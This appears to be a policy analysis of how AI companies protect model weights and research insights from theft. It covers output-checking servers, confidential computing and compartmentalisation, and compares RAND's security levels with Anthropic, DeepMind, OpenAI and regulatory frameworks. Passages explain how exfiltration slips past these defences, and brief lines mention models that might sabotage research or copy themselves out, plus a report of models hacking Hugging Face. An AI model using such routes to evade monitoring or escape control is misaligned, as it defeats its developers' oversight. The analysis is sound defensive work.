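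The company records every question, answer and random seed, and a separate trusted server recalculates a random sample of the answers. If an attacker has altered an answer to carry hidden data, some of its words won't match the recalculated version. Unaltered answers can also differ slightly because chips don't always round numbers in the same way, so an attacker can still hide a little data in those differences. In tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters, the check limited this hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing the weights of the 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

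Compression would offset much of this gain. A copy 16 times smaller would take about two weeks to steal, which is long enough for a security team to respond but far too short for the model to become outdated. The scheme also assumes that the attacker hasn't compromised the checking server or the records, can't predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to get the weights out. It is a promising defence for a public service, but the checking server becomes another machine to protect.

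Customers may also be able to learn about the weights from the model's normal answers. RAND reports that researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary access. Its experts' views on stealing a full model this way ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. A customer could also train a new model to imitate the answers, which is known as distillation. Ten million answers of 2 KB each total only 20 GB, so a cap on data would do little to prevent this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that a model's refusals might keep a distilled copy from acquiring dangerous capabilities. If such attacks prove plausible, it recommends detecting them and limiting how much each customer can use the model.

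### Confidential computing

Encrypting the stored weights doesn't protect the copy that a computer loads to run the model. Confidential computing protects that copy by keeping it encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment.

The developer also needs to know that it is sending the weights to a genuine protected area running the right code. The chip proves this through attestation, which in simplified form works as follows:

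1. The chip creates two matching keys inside the protected area. One locks data, and only the other can unlock it. The unlocking key never leaves the chip.
2. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the code it has loaded. It signs a report containing the fingerprint and the locking key, using an identity key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The developer checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches approved code.
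4. If both checks pass, the developer locks the weights with the chip's key and sends them. Nobody else can open them, including the owner of the computer.

Step 3 relies entirely on the chip maker. Someone who stole the maker's signing keys could make an ordinary computer pass as a secure chip and receive the weights. The maker could also sign malicious firmware, which the chip would accept. With confidential computing, a developer therefore has to trust the chip maker instead of the data centre's operator and administrators. This is often better, since a developer may use many data centres but chips from only a few makers.

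RAND sets three conditions for using the technique to protect weights. The protected area must resist physical attacks, the key must exist only inside it, and it must run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The third condition matters most against insiders. Attestation shows only that the code was approved, so if an employee gets approval for a program that prints the weights, the chip will run it.

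RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although the AI chips of 2024 did not meet the first condition. In March 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* found that commercial products still excluded physical attacks from the threats they defend against. It also found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, so compromising that processor could expose the weights. The draft calls for AI chips that control their own isolation and encrypt the data they send to one another, because large models run across many chips.

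For public services at SL5, RAND goes further and recommends a tamper-proof device that can run and fine-tune a model but has no function for releasing its weights. The idea comes from the devices that guard the master keys behind secure websites. RAND knew of no such device for AI models in 2024, and it did not settle how multiple devices could share one model or keep its weights synchronized during training.

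### What gets past these limits

Someone who carries a 10 TB disk out of the building in one minute moves data at 167 GB per second, regardless of network speed. Encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the key, but many weight files are unencrypted at some point. RAND therefore calls for a ban on phones, laptops and storage devices near the protected machines at SL4.

The protected system's limits also don't cover copies kept outside it. Besides the forgotten copies on laptops, training leaves behind intermediate versions of a model, and backups may sit on less secure servers. RAND's examples from other fields include a stolen laptop that held personal data on 17.5 million US veterans and serving soldiers. If a copy leaks this way, the company may only be able to find out where the leak came from. Brown and colleagues tested three defences and preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden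 mark in the weights that helps the owner trace a stolen copy, because it needed few resources and was fairly hard to remove. Giving every copy a different mark could show which one had leaked.

A tampered chip defeats confidential computing because it can reveal the weights or sign a false attestation report. The stolen data still has to leave the building, so a cap on outbound data enforced by separate equipment would slow the theft. It makes sense to buy that equipment from a different manufacturer, as with paired encryptors. An order to disclose the weights defeats all of these limits if the company has to release the data itself.

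A limit on outbound bandwidth does not stop the theft of small secrets. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes, which takes less than a thousandth of a second to send at 100 KB per second. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, so a company has to protect its keys by other means, such as splitting them between people or locking them inside chips.

### Secrets small enough to remember

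Much of an AI company's most valuable knowledge also fits in small files. RAND's report on algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (20 July 2026), covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A 20-page description of a new training method might take up 60 KB. Even at 400 KB an hour, RAND's example of a strict limit at SL3, an attacker could copy it out in nine minutes. A researcher could also remember the main idea and take it with her, which no network limit can prevent.

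Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors for insights, compared with 38 for weights, and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. The experts they consulted rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs. For weights, bribery received the lowest score for OC1 and OC2. This difference makes sense because an amateur who chats with a researcher at a conference, or sees her screen on a train, might learn a technique but could not obtain terabytes of weights.

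The match between attacker attributes and controls therefore changes. Insider access matters more because anyone who understands a technique can pass it on. Patience matters less for getting the information out, since copying it doesn't take long, but it still helps an attacker place a recruit. A skilled hacker may need to break into only an engineer's laptop, not the heavily defended servers that hold the weights. Two-person rules lose much of their value because neither person can stop the other from remembering a technique.

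The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Suppose 40 researchers know a technique and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to sell it. The chance that at least one would do so is 33 per cent. If the company divides the technique into four parts and tells ten researchers about each, the chance that a buyer could get all four parts is about one in 12,000. But the chance of losing at least one part is still 33 per cent, and a good engineer might guess the rest.

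Compartmentalisation also makes it harder for researchers to combine their ideas. The measures at ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, but ISL4 and ISL5 could involve shielded facilities and restrictions on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect measures that protect insights to disrupt work more than the equivalent measures for weights, because people use these insights in every conversation about their research. They allow a company to choose different levels for weights and insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. But the insight levels build on protection for the weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

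## Whether one level can cover several attacker attributes

Even if a company sets separate levels for weights and insights, each level still combines an attacker's skill, insider access, patience and legal reach into one number. The meaning of that number depends on which of the four methods in security standards the assessor uses. An assessor can merge the measures needed against different attackers into one list, add up points, base the level on the most extreme attribute, or rate each attribute separately.

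### One list for insiders and syndicates

OC3, the group that SL3 should stop, contains criminal hacking groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND acknowledges that OC3 is more diverse than the other groups, but kept these attackers together because a robust defence against each takes a similar level of investment, even though the measures overlap only partly. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes every measure needed against any of them. If hackers make measures A, B and C necessary, and insiders make B, C and D necessary, the benchmark includes all four.

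The grouping reflects the defender's costs and doesn't imply that an employee and a syndicate are equally capable or would attack in the same way. This is sensible for planning a budget, but it means that SL3 adds a whole new kind of attacker, the insider. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 and warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 may therefore have excellent defences against outside hackers and hardly any against its own staff.

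A union of controls is only as complete as the list of attackers it is based on. RAND tells defenders at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities because they are insiders, have zero-days, or have studied the system for longer than its developers. That assumption covers insider access, skill and something close to patience, but not legal reach, so RAND adds no measure to the SL3 list to counter it.

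A union of controls can also miss attackers who combine attributes. Suppose a narrow interface stops any employee who uses it as intended, and an isolated network stops any hacker outside the company. An employee with a hacker's skill could exploit a flaw in the interface from an authorised terminal. A syndicate could also get past both controls by bribing someone to plug in a device. A company would miss both attackers if it drew up one list for ordinary employees and another for outside hackers. RAND partly addresses this at SL3 by requiring two independent layers of security, and by giving an elite outside team access to the system's design and code to test insider threats.

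### Adding up points

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators who follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) rate an attack by how much it demands of the attacker, which they call attack potential. They give it points on five factors and add them up:

- Elapsed time runs from 0 points for up to a day, through 4 for up to a month, to 19 for more than six months.
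- Expertise runs from 0 for a layman, through 3 for a proficient person and 6 for an expert, to 8 for experts in several fields.
- Knowledge of the product runs from 0 for public information to 11 for information that only a few people at the developer have.
- Window of opportunity runs from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for an attack that needs at least a month of access.
- Equipment runs from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of specially made equipment.

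An attack with 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and above 24 is Beyond High. Adding points across factors makes sense because, according to Common Criteria, an attacker can often substitute one factor for another, such as expertise for time. Common Criteria also states that the point values have no mathematical proof and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

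The table applies the points to four invented attacks on model weights. Common Criteria evaluates products, not whole companies, so the scores are only illustrative.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist team with custom tools, one month | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 22 (High) |
| Volunteer who maintains a free program for three years | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 (High) |
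| Engineer who knows a closely held weakness | 1 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 16 (Moderate) |
| Ministry that orders the data-centre operator to hand over disks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 (Basic) |

The specialist team and the volunteer get the same total but need different defences. The methodology gives the example of a key that changes every week, which defeats any attack that needs two weeks with the same key. That might stop the specialists but not the volunteer, whose program is already inside the system and can use whichever key is current.

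The scale also gives the same 19 points for time to any attack that takes more than six months, whether it takes seven months or three years. If an expert needs that long, the total is at least 25, which is Beyond High, and a product with such a weakness can pass even the strictest level of testing. The person who planted the backdoor in XZ Utils spent more than two years on it, so an evaluator who judged that person an expert would have rated the attack Beyond High.

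None of the five factors represents legal power. An evaluator who counted the ministry's order as a successful attack would have to fail the product at every level, because the order takes so little effort. More likely, the evaluator would not list the order, since it targets a company and exploits no flaw in the product.

However, Common Criteria adds points only within a single attack. Evaluators list the possible attack scenarios, and a product fails if even one succeeds with fewer points than the chosen level allows. In the methodology's example, a product aiming for the top level fails because of one successful attack worth 21 points. A strong defence against one attack therefore can't make up for a weak defence against another. A scheme for AI companies that added up protection scores across attributes would copy the addition without this safeguard.

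### The highest need and the weakest defence

US federal agencies choose security requirements with a rule called the high-water mark. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, known as FIPS 199, an agency rates the harm that a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high. The system then takes the highest of its ratings. Knox Systems, a vendor, cites NIST's example of law-enforcement investigations, where confidentiality is high and the other two are moderate, so any system that holds such information counts as high-impact. According to *Selecting Security Control Baselines*, agencies then use the result to select the system's security controls under a second standard, FIPS 200 (NIST, 2006).

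The high-water mark sets the requirement for the whole system at its greatest need, so the matching rule for scoring defences uses the system's weakest protection. With needs *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, and protections *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the system passes when the smallest *p* is at least as large as the largest *n*.

A high-impact label under FIPS 199 indicates how bad a breach would be, but not which attackers could cause one. RAND's SL4 benchmark still relies on FIPS 199 indirectly, because the benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's requirements for cloud services that hold high-impact data.

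The high-water mark can also demand too much. For a research copy of a model's weights, a breach of confidentiality could be disastrous, while a day without access would be a minor inconvenience. An agency that applied the rule literally would still protect availability to the highest standard, for example by keeping a backup at a second site, which would create another copy of the weights to guard. RAND's SL5 benchmark instead puts security well ahead of availability.

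### A separate rating for each dimension

Safety engineers have long used single numbers to rate protection. *Security Assurance Levels* (Gilsinn and Schierholz, 2010) describes how safety integrity levels (SILs) had let engineers use a system's probability of failure to summarise the protection it needs. A single number works because it measures only how likely the system is to fail. According to Peterson, a specialist in industrial control systems, the top level, SIL 4, corresponds to a dangerous failure rate between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and SIL 1 to a rate roughly a thousand times higher.

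Gilsinn and Schierholz considered a single number much harder to justify for security than for safety, because security has a wider range of consequences and of events that could lead to them. They proposed a vector, or list of separate levels, instead. Their proposal was part of the work behind IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems such as those in power stations and factories. The vector has one level for each of the standards' seven foundational requirements, in this order: identifying users, controlling what they may do, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability. A system that protects data well but reacts slowly to intrusions might be rated (3, 3, 3, 4, 3, 1, 2).

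The vector shows a gap in response time, but it would not necessarily show a gap against one of the four attacker attributes. The seven requirements are things a defence should do. Peterson reports that the levels within each requirement rise from protection against casual or accidental violations to protection against deliberate ones, first by simple means, then by sophisticated means, and finally by sophisticated means with extended resources. Each requirement therefore uses the same single scale of attackers, much like RAND's. A control system could score 4 on every requirement even if its owner were legally bound to hand over the data.

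IEC explains that an assessor applying IEC 62443 divides a site into zones, joined by communication links called conduits, and sets a target security level for each according to its risk. iTeh Standards' *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019* (2019) distinguishes these targets from the levels a system is capable of and the levels it achieves. AI companies would benefit from setting separate targets for the machines that train a model and the ones that serve it to customers, because they are exposed to different people. They would also benefit from distinguishing capability from achievement, because a chip capable of confidential computing doesn't provide that protection until someone turns the feature on.

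NIST made a similar change to its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, in 2017. It replaced a single level of assurance with three separate levels, for confirming who a person is, for the strength of the login, and for passing proof of a login from one organisation to another. A service might need a strong login without needing to know users' real names, and a single level could not represent that combination.

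### One system under all four rules

A hypothetical company runs its model in a rented data centre abroad. It updates its software promptly, keeps the weights on an isolated network, requires dual authorisation for copies and checks its suppliers with reasonable care. But the data centre's operator holds the encryption keys, so a government that can compel the operator can read the weights. On a scale from 0 to 5, the company's protection scores 4 against skill, 4 against insider access, 3 against patience and 1 against legal reach. The score for legal reach is 1 rather than 0 because the operator has promised to contest any order in court.

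The table shows the company's result under each rule, with and without legal reach on the list of dimensions. For the union, the company's level is the highest one for which it has every listed measure. For the sum, the table gives the average so that the results are comparable.

| Rule | With legal reach on the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Union of measures | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of points (average) | 3 | 3.7 |
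| Weakest dimension | 1 | 3 |
| Separate ratings | 4, 4, 3, 1 | 4, 4, 3 |

If legal reach is one of the rated attributes, its own rating shows the weakness, and only averaging the ratings hides it. A second company rated 3 against every attribute would also average 3, although no ministry could get its weights as easily. The first company could raise its other three ratings to 5 and average 4, but the order to the operator would work as well as before.

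If legal reach is missing from the list, none of the four rules reveals the weakness. The first company looks at least as good as the second under all four, and better under the sum and the separate ratings. The choice of dimensions therefore matters more than the choice of rule, and separate ratings don't help if the relevant dimension is left out.

The union and the weakest dimension give the same results unless a measure is in place but doesn't work. To complete the list for level 3, a company needs every measure that level 3 requires against every attribute, which amounts to scoring at least 3 on each. But an assessor who uses the union only counts the measures the company has installed, while one who scores the weakest dimension has to judge how well the company protects the weights.

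Using the weakest dimension as the overall rating can hide differences between companies. A company rated 1 against everything, which any competent criminal could rob, gets the same result as the company in the example. A customer that isn't worried about the operator's government would want to know the difference. The rule also gives a company no credit for fixing anything except its worst problem.

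### The argument against a single level

The case that one level can't cover several attributes has three premises:

1. The attributes are independent, so an attacker can have a lot of one and little of the others.
2. Controls against one attribute don't make up for gaps against another.
3. A level is one number.

The conclusion is that passing a level can't show that a system is protected against all four attributes.

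The first premise is true if independence means only that such attackers can exist. The employee, the volunteer and the ministry in the earlier examples each rely on a different attribute, so ranking them from weakest to strongest would require deciding, for example, how many years of patience equal one court order. But a level does not need a ranking if it sets a limit for every attribute, because it then covers any attacker who stays within all the limits.

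The table uses the same 0 to 3 scale as the earlier example. For each class, it lists the most skill, insider access, patience and legal reach that an attacker in that class may have.

| Attacker (skill, insider access, patience, legal reach) | Class up to (2, 2, 1, 0) | Class up to (3, 3, 3, 0) | Class up to (3, 3, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group (2, 0, 1, 0) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
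| Employee (1, 2, 0, 0) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Volunteer (1, 0, 3, 0) | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| State service (3, 1, 3, 2) | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| Ministry (0, 0, 0, 2) | Outside | Outside | Covered |

The class in the second column takes the higher value of each attribute from the criminal group and the employee, so it resembles OC3. The volunteer falls outside it because he is more patient, although he is less skilled than the criminals and has less access than the employee. The class in the third column roughly matches RAND's top categories, which describe a foreign state that steals in secret. A system that could resist everyone in that class would still lose its weights to a ministry with no technical staff.

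A single level could still cover several attacker attributes that are independent of each other. But a level tied to particular attackers, such as syndicates and dishonest employees, shows little about security against people with unusual combinations of attributes.

The second premise is too strong, since a cap on outgoing data can make up for weaknesses against hackers, employees and tampered components at once. The argument still works as long as the other controls leave at least one gap open, such as the order to the operator in the invented company.

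The third premise is true, but it supports the conclusion less well than it seems to. If a university awards degrees only to students who pass every examination, an employer can infer from the degree alone that a student passed them all. The employer couldn't rely on the degree in this way if the university went by average marks, or if it had never examined the subject the employer cares about. Similarly, a single level can show how well a company does on every attribute if the company has to reach that level on each one.

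A sum need not hide a weakness either, if assessors add up risks instead of protection scores. Suppose the invented company faces a yearly chance of losing its weights of 1 per cent to hackers, 1 per cent to an employee, 2 per cent to an implant and 20 per cent to a legal order, all independent. Its chance of losing them in at least one of these ways is 23 per cent. Halving the risk from hackers would lower that total by less than half a percentage point, so the company could not reduce it much without addressing legal orders.

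Nobody has reliable figures to use. Engineers can count how often valves fail because the failures aren't deliberate. But Peterson points out that attackers' motivation varies with the target, and that data on threats and compromise rates for control systems are lacking. The data are presumably worse for AI companies, where few thefts are publicly known.

The conclusion is therefore too broad. Passing a level does not show coverage of several attributes if assessors let strengths offset weaknesses, leave an attribute off the list, or test attacker attributes only one at a time. RAND's levels don't let strengths offset weaknesses, but they do leave out attributes, most clearly legal reach.

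### Replies in defence of a single level

In principle, one level can cover several attacker attributes if it includes every measure that each attribute calls for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply this idea again in the follow-up report on algorithmic insights, where they add insider-risk controls and supply-chain assurance together at the third insight level. But it is hard to know when a list of measures is complete, and RAND assumes that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts. RAND also warns that a very prescriptive framework can draw an organisation's attention away from its own security needs and towards a predefined set of requirements. A company that works through every measure may have little time left to look for what the list omits.

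Another reply is that the attributes occur together in practice. The most skilled attackers are states, which also have patience, money for bribes, and legal powers. RAND's nested categories reflect this. If the attackers who matter most have every attribute, a defence against them also covers everyone else.

A combined scale works fairly well for skill, insider access and patience, but badly for legal reach, which depends on where the company, its host and its staff are. A country whose intelligence service is small and has little skill may still be able to get the weights from a data centre on its territory by sending a letter demanding them. Judged by staff and budget, that letter would look like an amateur attempt, which even SL1 should stop. A combined scale is therefore most likely to place a dangerous attacker too low when the attacker relies on legal reach.

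A state with all four attributes also doesn't have to use the most impressive one. If defeating the isolated network takes three years and an order to the host takes three weeks, the state will probably choose the order. A level based on tests of the network would overstate how hard the theft would be for that state.

The practical argument for a single level is that policy needs a simple threshold. A regulator has to decide whether a company may train or release a model, and "level 4 or above" is easier to write into a rule than a list of twelve ratings for four attributes in three zones. Peterson objects to the vector for this reason. He grants that the added complexity may be necessary, but says that it moves away from the simple number that owners of control systems want. He also notes that Gilsinn and Schierholz leave open which controls a system needs for a given level, and with a vector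 that question has to be answered seven times.

RAND defends predefined levels because organisations that set their own security requirements can reach very different views of what robust security means. That may be acceptable when a company bears its own losses, but a stolen frontier model could harm everyone else.

These are good reasons to have a threshold, and a threshold is compatible with separate ratings. A regulator could require at least 3 on every attribute and get a yes-or-no answer, while the company's customers and security team saw all four ratings. The regulator could also set different minimums, say 4 against skill and 2 against legal reach, for a model whose main danger is misuse by criminals. Readers could then see from the published ratings how much protection a passing company has against each attribute. A simple average would do more harm, because companies would have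 a reason to improve whichever ratings were cheapest to raise.

RAND can also reply that it never offered certificates. It says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and in 2026 it described the framework for algorithmic insights as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It also says that judging which real systems meet the requirements is difficult and even controversial. RAND proposes that a benchmark can help to show that a company consistently falls short of what experts expect and so may be vulnerable to the matching attackers. It doesn't claim that a company with every measure on the list is safe.

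That is a fair answer to anyone who blames RAND for the gap, but it doesn't help a reader who takes a company's claim to have "reached SL3" as proof of protection against all attackers up to OC3. A company that announces SL3 after completing the benchmark's list has shown only that it has the listed measures in place.

### What a single level would need to certify coverage

A single level could certify coverage of all four attributes if it met five conditions:

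1. The named class of attackers has a limit for each attribute, including the countries whose legal orders the system should withstand. The limits cover what an attacker could acquire while the certificate lasts, for example by bribery.
2. A company has to meet the requirement on every attribute, with no averaging.
3. Assessors consider attackers who reach all the limits at once, such as a skilled hacker with an accomplice inside and a year to spend.
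4. The assessment includes every place where the weights or their keys are, including backups, hosts and customers' premises.
5. For each attribute, the evidence comes from a test that the system could have failed.

The fifth condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the attributes call for different tests. Penetration testers can measure resistance to skill directly. A company can stage an insider attack by giving a tester an ordinary engineer's account. Testers can't wait three years to test patience, but they can start where a patient attacker would end up, for example with an implant already installed or an employee already trusted. Legal reach calls for a paper exercise in which lawyers list every organisation and person able to read the weights or the keys, and work out what each country could order them to do. RAND's SL3 and SL4 benchmarks include penetration tests, insider-threat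 tests and staged attempts to take the weights out, but no such legal exercise.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an attack works one time in ten, five independent attempts will all fail 59 per cent of the time, and it takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5 per cent. A company may be able to stage 29 login thefts, but it can't stage 29 top-priority state operations, so evidence for SL5 will always consist largely of arguments about how the system works, backed by tests of its parts.

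A certificate would also need an expiry date. RAND's feasibility scores describe the attacks of 2024, and the 2026 results on compressing stolen weights weakened a defence even though the defended machines had not changed.

SL3 does not meet the first condition for patience or legal reach, though a suitably tested company could use it to make a narrower claim about criminal groups and ordinary dishonest employees. SL5 comes closer, since its reference attacker has years to spend and access built up over decades. But its definition requires only a plausible claim, and the matching attackers have no stated limit on legal reach. A limit could be added, such as a rule that no host outside the developer's home country may hold a key. It could not sensibly cover the home country, because the developer has to obey the courts there, so an SL5 certificate would have to name that government as an exception.

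## What AI developers and regulators claim to cover

AI companies and regulators publish statements about which attackers a company's security should stop. Several name a class of attackers, and Anthropic also lists attackers it excludes. None is a certificate that covers every attacker attribute.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Earlier versions tied the safeguards on a model to what it could do, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 standard protects models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

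The security half of ASL-3 deals with theft. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic put into effect on 14 May 2025, a company at ASL-3 is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy specifies which attackers this includes:

- **In scope**: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees (with exceptions), and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
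- **Out of scope**: state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new chains of exploits or by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build such chains from zero-days.

Anthropic's list limits how skilled an attacker the company expects to withstand, but not how patient, and it doesn't mention legal powers. Because it sorts attackers by who they are, it is hard to apply to some attacks. A criminal gang that spent three years maintaining a free program in order to plant a backdoor would be in scope, but a state that did the same to reach Anthropic would not, although the malicious code might be identical.

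Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for a state weapons programme that already employs experts, but less so if the state sells the weights or loses control of them, since people without that expertise could then use the model.

ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3 because both are numbered three. SL3 should likely thwart insiders as well as syndicates, whereas ASL-3 covers only some insiders.

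### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

A footnote to version 2.2 divides insider risk into two kinds. "Basic" risk comes from people who have no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. "Sophisticated" risk comes from people who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. ASL-3 covers basic risk but excludes sophisticated risk and risk from any insider whom a state has compromised.

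The definition of a "sophisticated" insider depends only on access, not on skill. An engineer who loads the weights every day is a sophisticated insider even if she has never broken into anything, while a gifted hacker in the marketing department is a basic insider. The protection claimed for ASL-3 therefore doesn't extend to the simplest insider attack, in which someone with permission to use the weights copies them.

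The excluded group could also be large. A company that replaces permanent access with temporary access reduces the risk on any given day, but everyone who can request access still counts as sophisticated.

Earlier versions excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* web page, which logs changes to the policy, calls the May 2025 amendment a minor revision. The amendment took effect in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet the standard, so critics could object that the company narrowed the standard to fit the security it already had.

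Anthropic explained that, for chemical and biological weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. It added that the small number of employees able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the level of risk. For models that automate AI research, its main concern was that the models might sabotage the company's work, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

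The argument about employees depends on how likely each one is to steal. In the earlier table, a group of 50 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, had a 39 per cent chance of including at least one thief. If each person's chance were 0.1 per cent, the group's would be about 5 per cent. Anthropic gave no estimate of the individual chance, and nobody has good data for making one.

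A company can fix a jailbreak once it finds it, and ASL-3 requires a prompt fix, but the company can't recall stolen weights. If a thief published them, many people would permanently have an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic wanted to prevent. A comparison of theft and jailbreaks therefore has to consider how long each failure lasts as well as how likely it is.

Anthropic's practices may be better than its claim. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 controls, and many of them would hinder an engineer with access:

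- Several people must authorise access to the weights, and access is temporary and needs a written justification.
- Research tools work without giving their users the weights directly.
- Fake weight files act as traps, so that anyone who opens one sets off an alarm.
- External testers simulate insider attacks and tampered software.

When Anthropic activated the standard, it also described limits on outgoing data and said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It has not claimed that its security would stop an engineer from stealing the weights, so such a theft would not show that it had broken its own standard. An outsider may still reasonably guess that the theft would be hard.

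### What the 2026 policy promises

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plan is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The recommendations for the industry go much further:

- For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
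- For models that could automate AI research, developers should also make a strong argument that no group of users, including one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. This too would probably mean roughly SL4.
- At that second threshold, even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should gain little help in causing catastrophic harm.

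The last recommendation reverses the treatment of insiders in ASL-3, but Anthropic does not commit to it. The company says it can't follow the recommendations on its own, because careful developers would fall behind and the least careful would set the pace. Nevo similarly argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft and loses ground to rivals if it pays for security they don't buy.

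The SL4 recommendation also makes an unusual exception for attackers bound by a credible safety regime. Developers would calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, and those inside it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Which attackers a developer should defend against would then depend on politics as well as the attackers' abilities. If a government left the regime, a company's security could suddenly become inadequate without any change to its systems.

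Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, describes the company's near-term plans. Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but the prototype did not focus on comparable physical security. In May the company had been sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It had also built a system that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, similar to the checks on outgoing answers described earlier.

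Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate AI research as soon as early 2027, and it recommends roughly SL4 to the industry at that point. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of measures to broadly improve its security by 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, the models would arrive before the security improvement.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has since postponed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of a model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. The company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January is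 unsatisfactory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company told investors about a pre-training pause of more than a month for the same purpose.

Some of Anthropic's security measures address insiders. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic is reducing the number of human and automated accounts that can reach the weights and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. These steps make theft harder for people whom ASL-3 excludes from its scope, but they don't change which attackers the company claims to stop.

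### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels directly. Nevo reports that under version 2.0, a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event would call for SL2, which does not cover cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3, which applies to a broadly similar danger, covers syndicates and some employees.

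Because the framework borrows RAND's levels, readers can look up what SL2 means and which attackers it leaves out. The framework also inherits RAND's gaps, including the lack of any clear place for legal orders.

Nevo judges OpenAI's Preparedness Framework more harshly. He finds that version 2 commits to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that significantly increase the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism. If so, outsiders cannot hold the company to protecting against any stated class of attackers, whatever its actual security is like.

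Nevo was describing the 2025 versions, and Google DeepMind published a new one that September, so both judgements may be out of date. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders can't learn from the pause which thieves OpenAI's security should stop.

### Rules in the EU, California and Illinois

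The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define a security goal that names the attackers their measures are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later.

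The Code covers insiders more broadly than ASL-3 because it makes no exception for people with access to the weights. Its measures against insiders include background checks on staff who could reach unreleased weights, and it also treats a model that might copy itself out of the company as an insider threat. It covers states only through the last category. A company that expected no state to target it could leave states out of its goal, so readers have to check each company's goal to see how strong it is.

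California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The law leaves each developer to decide how capable an insider or outsider it should be able to stop, so a developer could truthfully publish a short description of weak measures.

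The duty covers only "unauthorised" transfers, so it probably doesn't apply when a court orders a company to hand over its weights, because the order gives the transfer legal authority. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a data-centre operator receives a foreign order, since the operator's government would have authorised the transfer but the developer would not.

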